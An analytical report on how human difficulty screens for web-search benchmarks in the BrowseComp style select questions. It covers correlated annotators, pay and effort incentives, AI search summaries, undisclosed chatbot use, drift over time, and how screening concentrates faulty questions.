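The survival formula depends on the annotators' results being independent, but people who work separately may still fail for the same reasons. Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately in the hope that the versions won't all fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* found that the individual programs were extremely reliable, but the number of tests on which more than one failed was substantially higher than independence would predict.

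One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for every program. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* builds on a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee and points out that the choice of input and the choice of program play symmetric roles in it. In a difficulty screen, the questions correspond to the inputs and the annotators to the programs.

Some joint failures are harmless because they happen when a question really is harder than the others. In the mixed pool the average p is 0.225, so the formula predicts that 47% of drafts survive three annotators. The true figure is 54%, because the hard drafts survive one annotator after another. The screen still works as intended, but a builder can't predict how many drafts it will remove from the average solve rate alone.

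When annotators resemble each other more than they resemble people in general, their shared failures can make a question look harder than it is. Three people from the same company may have similar schooling and hobbies, use the same search engine and type much the same first query. If a question depends on a remark in a video about a driving game, and none of the three follows channels about such games, all three may fail on a question that many other people would find easy. Their three failures are then little more evidence of difficulty than one failure would be.

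The size of the effect depends on how strongly the annotators' results are correlated. The table below shows the chance that a question is kept if 30% of people would solve it in time. It uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for this kind of dependence. A correlation of 0 means the annotators' results are independent, and a correlation of 1 means the annotators all succeed or all fail.

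| Correlation between annotators | Survives three annotators | Survives five annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 47% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |

At a correlation of 0.2, three annotators remove as many of these questions as 2.4 independent annotators would. At 0.5, they remove only as many as about 1.8 independent annotators would, and adding two more of the same kind makes little difference.

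When all three annotators fail on many drafts, a builder can't tell from the screening sheets whether the drafts are hard or the annotators have the same gaps in their knowledge. Testing some of the surviving drafts on people recruited elsewhere would help. If the new people solve many more of them, the original annotators probably shared those gaps.

Choosing annotators who differ from each other can reduce the problem. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* shows that diverse development methods lower the chance that several programs fail at once, and the same reasoning applies to people. Suppose football fans have a 60% chance of solving a question in time and everyone else has no chance. If the builder picks three fans half the time and three non-fans the other half, the question survives 53% of the time. If each trio instead has one fan or two fans, equally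 often, it always includes someone who might solve the question, which then survives only 28% of the time. That is lower than the 34% for three independent annotators with p = 0.3, although the average annotator has a 30% chance of solving the question in all three cases.

### The strongest annotator

Annotators also differ in general search skill. Zhou and colleagues said they had a second person try each question because people vary in search ability and prior knowledge. When a single solve removes a question, the best searcher in the group has by far the most influence over which questions are kept.

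When annotators differ in ability, the chance that a question is kept is the product of their individual chances of failing to solve it. Suppose two annotators each have a 10% chance of solving a question in time and a third has a 60% chance. The question is kept with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 32%. It would be kept 81% of the time with only the two weaker annotators, and 40% of the time with only the strong one. Adding the weaker annotators to the strong one therefore lowers the chance of keeping the question by less than eight percentage points. If removal took two solves, the question would be kept 88% of the time, because the strong annotator could not remove it alone.

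The choice of annotators therefore matters, because two equally hard drafts can have very different chances of being kept under the same written rule. A team of twelve might have three strong searchers and nine weaker ones, with the same solve rates of 60% and 10%. If the builder forms trios at random, 38% of them contain no strong searcher. Those trios keep the question 73% of the time, compared with 32% for trios with one strong searcher.

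The remedy is to put exactly one strong searcher in every trio. Identifying them takes some calibration, such as giving everyone the same trial questions. Keeping the team stable also helps. If the strong searchers leave before the next version of the benchmark, the new questions will be easier even though the rule has not changed, and anyone comparing scores across versions may mistake the higher scores for progress in the models.

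### What another annotator costs

Failed attempts cost the most because they usually run to the full time limit. *LiveBrowseComp* reports paying roughly $9.60 an hour, so a 30-minute failure costs about $4.80. Each of the 335 final questions needed three failures, for a total of 1,005 attempts. If they all ran to the limit, they took about 500 hours and cost about $4,800. Attempts on the drafts that the screen removed add to this, but *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't report how many drafts there were. A fourth annotator would have added about 170 hours and $1,600 for the final questions alone.

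Builders can reduce the number of attempts by testing each draft on one person at a time and stopping at the first solve. In the mixed pool of 200 drafts, giving every draft to three people takes 600 attempts, while testing in sequence takes about 481 and keeps the same questions. The next table shows what each additional annotator adds in sequential testing.

| Annotator | Attempts needed | Easy drafts removed | Hard drafts lost |
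|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 40 | 5 |
| Second | 155 | 24 | 5 |
| Third | 126 | 14 | 5 |
| Fourth | 107 | 9 | 4 |
| Fifth | 94 | 5 | 4 |
| Sixth | 85 | 3 | 4 |

The first annotator removes one easy draft for every five attempts, the fifth removes one for every 18, and the sixth removes more hard drafts than easy ones. To reach a fixed benchmark size, the writers also have to replace every lost draft. For 100 final questions from a pool like this one, they need about 129 drafts with one annotator, 186 with three and 235 with five. A good BrowseComp-style question takes a lot of work to write, so replacing the lost drafts may well cost more than the extra annotators.

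Each extra check costs more with expert annotators. GPQA cost about $120,000 in total, with average pay of almost $100 an hour, according to the post on NYU's website. The post's rough breakdown for each question is 30 minutes of writing, 15 minutes for each of the two experts and 20 minutes for each of the three non-experts, so half of the two hours is spent showing that non-experts fail. In practice the non-experts spent over 35 minutes per question, partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. At $100 an hour, one more non-expert would cost about $58 per question, some twelve times as much as one more failed attempt for *LiveBrowseComp*.

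With a fixed amount of annotator time, a builder has to choose between more people and more time for each. Thirty minutes allows one 30-minute attempt or three ten-minute attempts by different people. Question C, which half of all people solve within five minutes, is kept half the time after the single long attempt but only 12.5% of the time after the three short ones. Question A, which everyone solves between the 11th and the 15th minute, is never kept after the long attempt and always kept after the short ones. Several short attempts are better at removing questions that are easy for people with the right background, while one long attempt is better at removing questions that anyone can answer with a little patience.

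## Who the annotators are and what "web search only" allows

The survival formula treats all failed attempts the same, but a failure is evidence of difficulty only if the annotator could search well, tried to find the answer, and used only the permitted tools. Annotators who search poorly or spend the half hour on something else produce the same "not solved" result as capable ones who run out of leads. An annotator who secretly asks a chatbot can cause the opposite error by solving a question that people find hard.

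### Testing search ability

*LiveBrowseComp* requires its question writers to have an undergraduate degree, strong English and previous annotation experience. Candidates then attempt ten BrowseComp questions using only web search and must solve at least two. They may not give up on a question until they have spent two hours on it, so a candidate who solves two and gives up on the other eight spends at least 16 hours on those eight.

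Requiring two solves out of ten is a lenient standard. A candidate with a 30% solve rate, about what people reach on BrowseComp, passes 85% of the time if the ten results are independent. A candidate with a 10% solve rate still passes 26% of the time. Requiring three solves would keep out more weak searchers, but it would also fail 38% of the candidates with a 30% solve rate.

The people who carry out the difficulty screen may well have passed this test, but the wording of *LiveBrowseComp* leaves it unclear. Its appendix divides the staff into annotators, who draft questions, and verifiers, who check them, and reports that all annotators passed. The three people who try each draft work in the verification stage and had no part in writing questions, yet *LiveBrowseComp* calls them annotators too. The test matters more for them than for the writers, because the screen can catch a weak writer's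 drafts, but not if weak screeners let easy ones through.

Aji and colleagues chose top undergraduates to try HyperBrowseComp's questions. The annotators for Thai came from a computer science school, and those for Indonesian and Vietnamese came from a business school. All had scored above 90% on an exam built from datasets for question answering and natural language inference, which means judging whether one statement follows from another. The exam tests careful reading, so someone could do well on it without being good at searching. The students only measured how hard the finished questions were, so their ability didn't affect which questions the benchmark contains.

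General search skill may not be enough either. One sample question in *LiveBrowseComp* describes a software flaw whose CVSS score (a standard severity rating) is 0.7 points higher than another flaw's. Someone who works with vulnerability databases knows where to look up these scores, but a good searcher from another field may spend ten of the 30 minutes learning what a CVSS score is.

It is better for a benchmark builder to choose screeners who are too skilled than screeners who are not skilled enough. *GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 373 search questions, used 15 graduate students who specialize in information retrieval. They searched for the answers and did not screen for difficulty, but people like them would make good screeners. If they can't solve a question in 30 minutes, ordinary users probably can't either, whereas three ordinary users failing is weak evidence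 that experts would fail. The drawback is that skilled screeners also remove some questions that most people would find hard.

### Pay and effort

In most annotation work, it shows when people are careless. For example, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (November 2026), which compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" means one person or several, reports excluding 23 of 41 crowdworkers, largely for inattention and poor work. All 41 still had to be paid, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

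A difficulty screen gives no such warning, because an idle annotator returns "not solved", which is also the honest result of most attempts at a hard question. The draft question then moves closer to inclusion in the benchmark, and nobody has an immediate reason to complain. The table shows how often a question passes a screen of three annotators if some attempts involve no real effort, assuming that idle attempts occur independently.

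| Share of idle attempts | Question that 30% of working annotators solve | Question that 50% solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 12.5% |
| A quarter | 47% | 24% |
| Half | 61% | 42% |

If annotators make no real effort on half the attempts, three of them remove fewer of these questions than two who always try. Vetted professionals probably slack off much less often, but we can't tell from the screening results alone.

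Hourly pay doesn't prevent idleness. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a rate of about $9.60 an hour, so a half-hour attempt earns about $4.80 whether or not the annotator searches. The advantage of hourly pay is that annotators don't lose money by working honestly on a question that turns out to be too hard.

Paying per solve reverses both effects. If annotators spend half an hour on each draft and solve one in ten, the builder would have to pay $48 per solve to match $9.60 an hour. An honest annotator would still have a 35% chance of solving none of ten drafts and earning nothing for five hours of work. People paid this way have a reason to abandon a difficult draft early for a more promising one, which again produces a failure without much effort. They also have more reason to share answers or use a chatbot.

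Pay per task lies in between. *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, paid $50 for each recorded demonstration, which usually took one to two hours. That works for demonstrations because the annotator has to deliver a complete search with evidence. In a difficulty screen, failure is an acceptable result, so an annotator can earn a fixed fee fastest by giving up immediately.

An hourly wage plus a bonus for each correct solve within the cutoff seems the best compromise, because the bonus rewards effort and the wage still pays annotators for time spent on questions they fail to solve. A small penalty for wrong answers can discourage guessing. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a study of explanations by AI models that interpret images, a participant's bonus rose by ten cents for a correct answer, fell by ten cents for a wrong one, and stayed the same if they said they were unsure.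 Under such a rule, participants gain on average from answering only if they are more than 50% sure, unless they have no bonus left to lose.

Bonuses for speed need more care. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) times people on office tasks and gives faster workers higher scores, but it sends poor work back and adds the revision time to their total. A screen could likewise reward fast solves, but it should do so only when the answer is correct.

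Builders can also test effort by mixing in control questions that most people solve in time. If 80% of annotators who try solve such a question, one who is trying will miss three in a row less than 1% of the time. Time spent is weaker evidence of effort. Lee and colleagues count K-BrowseComp's 44 unanswered attempts as 22 hours of unsuccessful search, but an idle annotator would also have used the full 30 minutes on each attempt.

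### AI answers on the search page

Most instructions for human searchers ban chatbots. Lee and colleagues, for example, allowed any conventional search engine and any public page, but not ChatGPT or similar assistants. The distinction between search and AI help used to be clear, but Google now often shows an AI Overview, a short answer written by its Gemini model, above the ordinary results. An annotator can therefore get help from AI without opening a chatbot.

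How often this happens depends heavily on the query. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent Google 11,500 queries in December 2025, including 5,000 representative queries from real users. They also tested a separate set of trending searches. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026.

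| Queries | Study | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Representative real queries | Grossman and colleagues | 51.5% |
| Factual queries phrased as questions | Grossman and colleagues | 86.2% |
| The same queries as keywords | Grossman and colleagues | 76.5% |
| Trending queries | Grossman and colleagues | 8.1% |
| Trending queries | Xu and colleagues | 13.7% |
| Trending queries phrased as questions | Xu and colleagues | 64.7% |

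The overall figure from Xu and colleagues is low mostly because they chose trending queries, which are often just a name. An annotator looking for a fact is more like the users behind the higher figures. Longer queries also trigger AI Overviews more often, so an annotator who pastes in whole clues will probably see more Overviews than one who types keywords.

The Overviews can distort a screen in either direction. A correct Overview can end a search in seconds and remove a question that would otherwise have survived. Google's AI can answer some hard questions, since AI Mode, a separate Google service that answers in conversation, got 7 of GISA's 22 single-answer questions right (31.82%) when Zhu and colleagues tested it. A wrong Overview may instead cause an annotator to follow a false lead or submit a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the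 cited pages did not support 11% of them.

Overviews also affect how people search. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found in data from March 2025 that users who saw an overview were less likely to click on a result and more likely to end their session. Those users could stop whenever they liked, so the effect on paid annotators may be smaller.

Benchmark builders have set opposite rules on whether annotators may use the AI summaries in search results. Zhu and colleagues restricted annotators to Google and prohibited them from even viewing its AI summaries. For HST-Bench, Alazraki and colleagues let annotators read the answer from the AI summary, as long as they didn't paste the question into a chatbot. Either rule could be described as "web search only". *LiveBrowseComp* uses almost exactly those words and doesn't mention AI summaries.

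Allowing or excluding Google's AI summaries can be reasonable, depending on whether the goal is to measure how hard a question is for someone using Google today or how hard it is for a person to find the evidence. Telling annotators to ignore the summaries is less reliable than hiding them, because they appear at the top of the page and an annotator may read the answer before recognizing what it is. Grossman and colleagues note that adding "-AI" to a query or switching to the "Web" tab removes them.

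The instruction "web search only" can also allow different tools in different years. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that exposure to AI Overviews rose by an average of 67% between 2024 and 2025 in the seven countries that already had them. Solve rates measured two years apart may therefore reflect different tools, even if both groups of annotators used only Google.

### Undisclosed use of chatbots

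Some annotators use chatbots even when the rules forbid it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed such responses. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants recruited through Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

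These figures are for writing tasks and may not apply to professional searchers, but cheating on a search question would be harder to spot. The researchers who noticed AI use mostly relied on the style of the text and on unusually fast completion. The answer to a BrowseComp-style question is a name or a number, which is too short to show a style, and the screen treats a fast completion as a sign that the question is easy.

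Annotators have a strong temptation to use a model, because models often do better than people. On the 60 questions in K-BrowseComp's human test, GPT-5.5 gave 26 correct answers, while people submitted an answer to only 16. Suppose an honest annotator has a 5% chance of solving a draft question, and one of the three screeners secretly uses a model with a 43% chance. The chance that none of the three solves the draft falls from 86% to 51%. The builder loses good questions, and those that remain are disproportionately ones this model can't answer, so the human screen partly acts as a model filter and has the same kind of bias.

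Warnings against using language models are the most common precaution, though Velutharambath and colleagues point out that they may give people the idea. Traps can catch some annotators who ignore the warnings. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a pilot in which an annotator was caught using a language model. The researchers then added warnings and hid instructions in white text in the task document. Readers wouldn't see this text, but a chatbot would receive it if the annotator copied the whole task instead of retyping the question.

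### Logging the search

Recording the search helps guard against both idleness and the use of forbidden tools. Zhu and colleagues built a browser extension that logs each Google query, the contents of the results page, every click, and the time of each action. Annotators turn it on when they start a question and export the log when they finish. Verifiers then check for two common faults: a missing first query, because the annotator started searching before turning the extension on, and unrelated browsing, because the annotator forgot to turn it off. If they find either, the question goes back for a new search.

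GISA's annotators made an average of 3.53 queries and opened an average of 19.03 pages per question. Most of its questions ask for whole tables, so these numbers aren't a standard for other benchmarks, but a builder can log the same activity to find attempts that involved little searching. A 30-minute failure with one query and two clicks is worth reviewing. A log can also show that an annotator opened the right page in the 29th minute, or opened it early and missed the answer, which a "not solved" label doesn't record.

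Screeners for *LiveBrowseComp* write their own lists of pages. These lists are better evidence than a solve time alone, but an annotator who skipped the work can fill in a plausible list afterwards. *VeriWeb* uses screen recordings, which reviewers check for prohibited actions. Recordings show more than a list of clicks but take longer to review. Neither method would catch someone using a chatbot on a phone.

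### Separate roles

Even a capable and honest annotator can give a misleading result through earlier contact with the question. Independence here means that the annotator didn't write the question, didn't check its answer, and doesn't exchange information with the others who try it. (This is separate from the statistical independence in the survival formula, which people can violate without ever meeting.)

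Annotators who have written other questions for the same benchmark also have an advantage, though it is less obvious than that of someone who wrote or checked the question being tested. A writer for *LiveBrowseComp* knows that every question starts from one of six data sources and could go straight to the film or earthquake database, which an outsider wouldn't think to do. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore screens its questions with people who took no part in writing any of them. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents, is less strict. Its human scores come from three annotators who had helped to create its questions and knew the documents, so outsiders would probably have done worse.

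HyperBrowseComp's validators are also question writers, whom Aji and colleagues chose for the quality of their work. The writers and validators regularly discussed unfinished questions as a group. This is a sensible way to find mistakes and make questions harder, but anyone who took part couldn't serve as an independent solver afterwards.

Annotators' attempts are not independent if they talk to each other. If one annotator finds the answer and tells the other two, the builder counts three solves, which does little harm when one solve is enough to remove the question. It does more harm if all three agree that a draft is hopeless and stop searching. *ELAIPBench* (2025), a benchmark on understanding AI research papers, keeps its annotators anonymous to one another to prevent collusion for rewards, and *LiveBrowseComp* also keeps its annotators anonymous. Anonymity protects less if the annotators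 work in the same office, as colleagues at one annotation company might.

### The date of the screen

A screen measures how hard a question is with the web and search engines available at the time. The question can become easier later, even if its wording and the annotators stay the same.

New pages can bring together clues that used to be on separate pages. The worked example in *LiveBrowseComp* is an eight-minute film released on March 2, 2026. A searcher may find only a database entry and a page or two about a film that new. A later review could make the question easy by mentioning the film's theme, production companies and director in one paragraph. Questions about recent events seem especially likely to become easier this way, though the obscure subjects favored in *LiveBrowseComp* may never attract much coverage. Pages also disappear, which makes a question harder or impossible to answer.

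Leaked answers have a more sudden effect. Once someone posts a question with its answer, anyone with the right query can solve it in a minute. Answers to BrowseComp questions have already leaked this way. *OfficeQA Pro* kept the benchmark's name from its annotators so that they couldn't look up the answers, but this doesn't help if searching for the question's text turns up the answer.

Search engines change too. Aji and colleagues ran the same models with different search tools and got very different scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 19.15% with its built-in search to 26.71% with the search service Exa, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 31.68% to 22.22%. These scores are for models, but people also depend on the results a search engine returns.

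Releasing a benchmark in encoded form guards only against leaks. Aji and colleagues publish HyperBrowseComp in encoded form with a decoding key, so that programs collecting web text don't pick up readable questions by accident. Anyone can still decode the questions, and a single user who posts them in plain text undoes the protection.

A fixed document collection offers more control than the open web. BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp, supplies documents for each question, some containing the evidence and others only looking relevant. Searches stay within this collection, so new pages and leaked answers on the open web can't affect them. The search tool still has to stay the same, because a better one could find the evidence faster. Searching a smaller collection is also a different task, so the builder would have to time people again instead of reusing solve times from the open web.

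A benchmark can keep using the open web and regularly update answers that have gone stale. Zhu and colleagues classify 150 of GISA's 373 questions as live, meaning their answers may change, and commit to updating those answers every month. The updates keep the answers correct and make memorized ones less useful, which matters more for models than for people. They don't restore difficulty, because a searcher can follow the same route to the new answer.

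Only new questions can do that, and they need a new screen. Replacing every question each quarter in a set the size of *LiveBrowseComp* would cost about $19,000 a year in failed screening attempts, not counting writing or checking. A cheaper option is to give a random sample of the old questions to new annotators once or twice a year, under the original rules, and replace the set when the share solved within the cutoff has clearly risen. This requires the builder to record when the first screen took place, which search engine was used, and whether AI summaries were visible.

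## Why a difficulty screen also collects faulty questions

People fail to solve questions that are hard, but they also fail to solve questions that are faulty because the reference answer is wrong, there is more than one valid answer, or no route leads to the answer. A difficulty screen records both kinds as "not solved" and keeps them.

Suppose a writer misread a date, so the reference answer names the wrong film. An annotator who finds the right film still fails, because the answers don't match. If the only page with a key clue has gone offline, everyone fails. A second valid answer does less damage, since some annotators will give the one the writer had in mind. If 30% of annotators find a valid answer in time, but half of them find the other one, only 15% count as having solved the question. By the survival formula, the question then has a 61% chance of passing a screen with three annotators,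 compared with 34% if it had a single answer.

A difficulty screen scores an annotator who found a different valid answer the same as one who found nothing, although in *LiveBrowseComp* a careful reviewer might be able to tell the two apart from the list of visited pages.

The screen removes most questions that a mistake has made easier, such as those with a clue that gives away the answer, but it keeps questions that a mistake has made harder.

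### The share of faulty survivors

The share of faulty questions among the survivors depends on three numbers. Let π be the share of drafts that are faulty, r the fraction of faulty drafts that survive the screen, and f the fraction of all drafts that survive. Out of N drafts, πN are faulty and πrN of those survive, while fN drafts survive in total. Dividing the second number by the third gives the faulty share of the survivors:

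θ = πr / f

Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions are faulty, and a difficulty screen keeps 400 drafts, including all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% to 12.5% (50 of 400), even though the screen introduces no new faults, because all 600 drafts it removes are sound.

A longer cutoff, more annotators, or anything else that lowers f without lowering r increases the faulty share. The next table shows the earlier mixed pool with 5% unsolvable drafts added. Half of the sound drafts in that pool are hard (5% of annotators solve them in time) and half are easy (40% do).

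| Annotators per draft | Hard share of survivors | Easy share | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 36.2% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 80.9% | 8.1% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 0.9% | 14.8% |

With five annotators, faulty questions already outnumber easy ones. A builder with money left would do better to spend it on checking answers than on a sixth annotator.

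Faulty drafts are also the most expensive to screen, because every attempt runs to the time limit. At the hourly rate in *LiveBrowseComp*, three failed half-hour attempts cost about $14.40. This is a reason to look for faults before the screen. Looking afterwards means checking fewer drafts, 400 instead of 1,000 in the first example. However, that check would need to catch 32 of the 50 faulty drafts that passed the screen just to bring their share back to the original 5%.

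### Label errors in image benchmarks

Measuring this effect requires a large set of items whose faults people have already identified. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each carry one of 1,000 labels, such as a breed of dog. People have relabeled its 50,000 validation images twice since its release. This let Guo keep only the images that a group of AI classifiers got wrong, as the builders of hard image benchmarks do, and count how many were mislabeled.

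| Screen | Images that survive | Survivors with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% |
| One classifier fails | About 25% | 28% |
| Four models fail | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% |

The strictest screen left 1,892 images. The classifiers had failed on most of them because the labels were wrong. Only 11% were the kind of image a difficulty screen is meant to find, a correctly labeled picture of a single object in which no classifier recognized anything that was there.

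The same figures show that a screen can raise the share of faulty items even while removing most of them. They imply that only about 21% of the mislabeled images survived all 66 classifiers, presumably because at least one classifier usually repeated the original labelers' mistake. But fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled images survived, so mislabeled images were about 12 times as likely to get through.

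These screens used models to filter vision questions. The formula also applies when people screen search questions, but the percentages don't carry over. Sixty-six classifiers are a far stricter screen than one to three annotators with a time limit, which suggests less enrichment in search benchmarks. But a person searching the web is unlikely to give the same wrong film title as the question writer, so r is probably closer to 1 for questions with a wrong reference answer.

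Strict screening doesn't always leave a benchmark full of errors. ImageNet-A consists of web images that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong and that human annotators then selected as clear pictures of single objects. Guo had one person label 200 of the released images without seeing any model's output. Of the 140 images this person could decide, 10% had a wrong label, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. That is no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%, so the release shows no measurable excess of wrong labels. The 60 undecided images make this result quite uncertain, because the error rate across all 200 would be 7% if their labels were all correct and 37% if they were all wrong.

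Human selection is a likely reason for the low figure. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet's own images of the same 200 classes, without human selection, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. AdVQA, a set of questions about images that AI models had answered wrongly, also supports this explanation. Guo expected it to have more disputed answers than VQA v2, an ordinary set of the same kind, but found fewer (10.5% against 19.2%). AdVQA's builders had removed questions that annotators judged invalid.

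A set can also stay hard once its faults are gone. Guo tested 36 other models on the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and these models averaged 22% accuracy. They averaged 44% on the 444 images whose labels both relabelings confirmed. Much of the apparent difficulty came from bad labels, but the models still failed on more than half of the images with confirmed labels.

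### When a second solve is out of reach

The usual way to check an answer is to have a second person work it out independently. If both people reach the same name or number, it is very probably right, because two people rarely make the same mistake by chance. This check was reliable for GSM1k, a set of grade-school math problems, because people solve such problems easily.

Checking answers by having a second person solve the questions doesn't work when people rarely solve them. In the human study accompanying *LiveBrowseComp*, people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. A second person would therefore fail to confirm about seven answers in ten, even if every answer were correct. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, a benchmark builder would need nine people per question for a 95% chance of at least one solve. For a question that one person in 20 can solve,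 the builder would need 59 people.

The difficulty screen makes the problem of faulty questions worse. When an annotator finds the reference answer within the cutoff, the builder discards the question, even though a matching second solve is the confirmation the builder needs.

A longer human study of the surviving questions recovers some of this evidence. Each solve confirms one answer, so the questions left unsolved are more likely to be faulty. In the example with 12.5% faulty survivors, if new people solve 30% of the set, all the faulty questions are in the other 70% and make up 17.9% of it. Builders can focus their checking there. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematical questions from a workshop, used models instead of people and sent the questions that no model solved back to their authors for another review.

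Wrong answers can also help identify faulty questions. In HyperBrowseComp's human test, 11 of 30 attempts ended with an answer marked wrong, and any of those could be a second valid answer. If two annotators working independently submit the same "wrong" answer, the reference answer is the first thing to check. Looking for these matches takes almost no extra work, as long as the screening sheet records each answer.

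### Tracing the evidence chain

Since these questions are much easier to check than to solve, builders can give a verifier the reference answer and the writer's sources. Verifiers for *LiveBrowseComp* visit every cited page and confirm that the answer meets every condition in the question. The paper's worked example asks for a film made by two companies, one named after a budgeting method from the 1970s in which each cycle starts from zero. The verifier checks the film's database entry, the company's own account of its name, and a third page that describes the film's theme and credits one artist as both director and lead actor.

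Checking each step of the chain catches dead links, wrong facts and gaps in the reasoning. It also finds missing routes, where a step has no page to support it. But a verifier who already knows the answer may accept a loose match that someone searching for it would have questioned. The chain also leads to only one answer, so following it can't show whether another would fit.

BrowseComp's builders released questions and answers without supporting pages, so outsiders had to reconstruct the chain of evidence behind each answer. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and asked for a page that supported each clue. The model returned no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and the researchers failed to download one or more of the pages for another 137. Fourteen university students checked the remaining 1,005. They marked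 the passage that supported each clue, and when evidence was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

Of the questions checked, 830 passed and 175 (17%) did not. In most of the 175 cases, the students couldn't gather enough evidence with reasonable effort, so the 17% is not an error rate. Some of those questions may be sound but depend on a page that is hard to find or no longer online. The checks took just over 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question, far less than the two hours or more that people spend on a single failed attempt to solve one.

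### Looking for rival answers

Nobody can inspect every film or actor to rule out a second valid answer, so builders generate plausible alternatives and test those. *LiveBrowseComp* uses four AI models with search tools (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.5), and each attempts every question eight times, giving 32 answers per question. Verifiers then check the different answers by hand, and the builders remove the question if any answer other than the reference meets all the conditions.

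How well this works depends on how often the models find the rival answer. If each run independently has a 5% chance of producing it, all 32 runs miss it 19% of the time. With a 2% chance, they miss it 52% of the time. The real chance of a miss is probably higher, because a model tends to repeat the same approach across runs.

Models also find valid answers least often when the search is hard. The same four models average about 33% on the finished benchmark, so most of their answers fail at least one condition, and verifiers learn little from them about whether another valid answer exists. This is a milder version of the problem with second solves. *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that absolute uniqueness "cannot be guaranteed".

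BrowseComp-ZH shows how common rival answers can be. The ten-minute screen left 404 questions. Zhou and colleagues had several AI systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, answer all of them and explain their reasoning. Annotators then checked whether any alternative answers also satisfied the question. They rejected 115 questions (28%) as ambiguous, and the remaining 289 became the benchmark.

The difficulty screen can explain only a small part of that 28%. It kept 84% of the drafts, so it can't have raised the share of ambiguous questions by more than a factor of 1.19 (1 / 0.84). Even if it kept every ambiguous draft, 115 of the original 480 (24%) were ambiguous before anyone timed them. Most of the ambiguity must have come from writing the questions backwards from the answer.

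The check can't have caught everything either. The best system Zhou and colleagues tested on the final set answered 42.9% of the questions correctly, so a rival answer that took a long search to find could easily have been missed.

Aji and colleagues repair ambiguous questions instead of discarding them. For each HyperBrowseComp question, a second annotator checks whether a substantially different person, place or thing also fits the clues. If so, the annotator asks for one or more fingerprints, such as the exact number of cat illustrations in a book.

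Unlike a list of model answers, a fingerprint also excludes rival answers that nobody has found. In the earlier example of 1990s television series, three clues left an average of 0.6 accidental matches. Adding a detail that only one series in a thousand shares would reduce that to 0.0006. But the detail has to be correct. If the book has 14 illustrations of cats and the writer puts 13 in the question, the extra clue makes a sound question faulty.

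HyperBrowseComp's writers also submit acceptable alternative forms of each answer and the exact location of the evidence, such as a page number or a time in a video. The alternative forms make a grader less likely to reject a correct answer over its spelling, and the locations make later checks much faster.

### Errors in published search benchmarks

Even questions that have passed a human check contain errors. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions that had passed the check by the 14 students. Their method uses an AI model to split a question into requirements and look for evidence that a given answer meets each one. The researchers reviewed the cases it flagged and confirmed ten errors, or 5% of the sample (95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%).

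One of the ten questions asks about a 2023 article on the allegorical theme of a 1980s animated film, and says the article's author once received the AIA Henry Adams Medal. The reference answer is *The Little Mermaid*, but the author and the medalist are different people with the same name. Someone tracing the evidence could easily miss this, because each clue has a page that appears to support it. Another question asks for a player's previous team and gives Jin Air Green Wings as the answer. The player had been on several teams, and the corrected version accepts any of three.

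Ten is probably an undercount. The method detects the first kind of error when the model produces the reference answer and then fails to find support for one of the requirements. It detects the second kind only if the model produces the rival answer. On questions where the model produces neither answer, both kinds can go undetected.

*Bathys* (2026), which introduces two search agents, lists eight BrowseComp questions whose reference answers caused trouble during grading. Two of those answers contain a misspelled name, such as "Masata Kato" for Masato Kato. In five other cases, an agent gave a fuller or slightly different form of the right answer. Such faults matter only if the grader is too strict, and here the grader accepted all the variants.

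The eighth question has a second valid answer. It asks for an actor born in the 1950s whose father was born in the 1920s and married in the 1940s. The actor "went to a school" founded in the 1940s, married between 1975 and 1985, and has two children. The reference answer is Rishi Kapoor, but Matthew Modine also fits, because he attended the Stella Adler Studio of Acting, which opened in 1949. The question's writer probably had an ordinary school in mind. Each clue covers about ten years, so it isn't surprising that two actors match. These eight cases came up by chance during grading, so they don't give an overall error rate for BrowseComp.

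### Audits of other hard question sets

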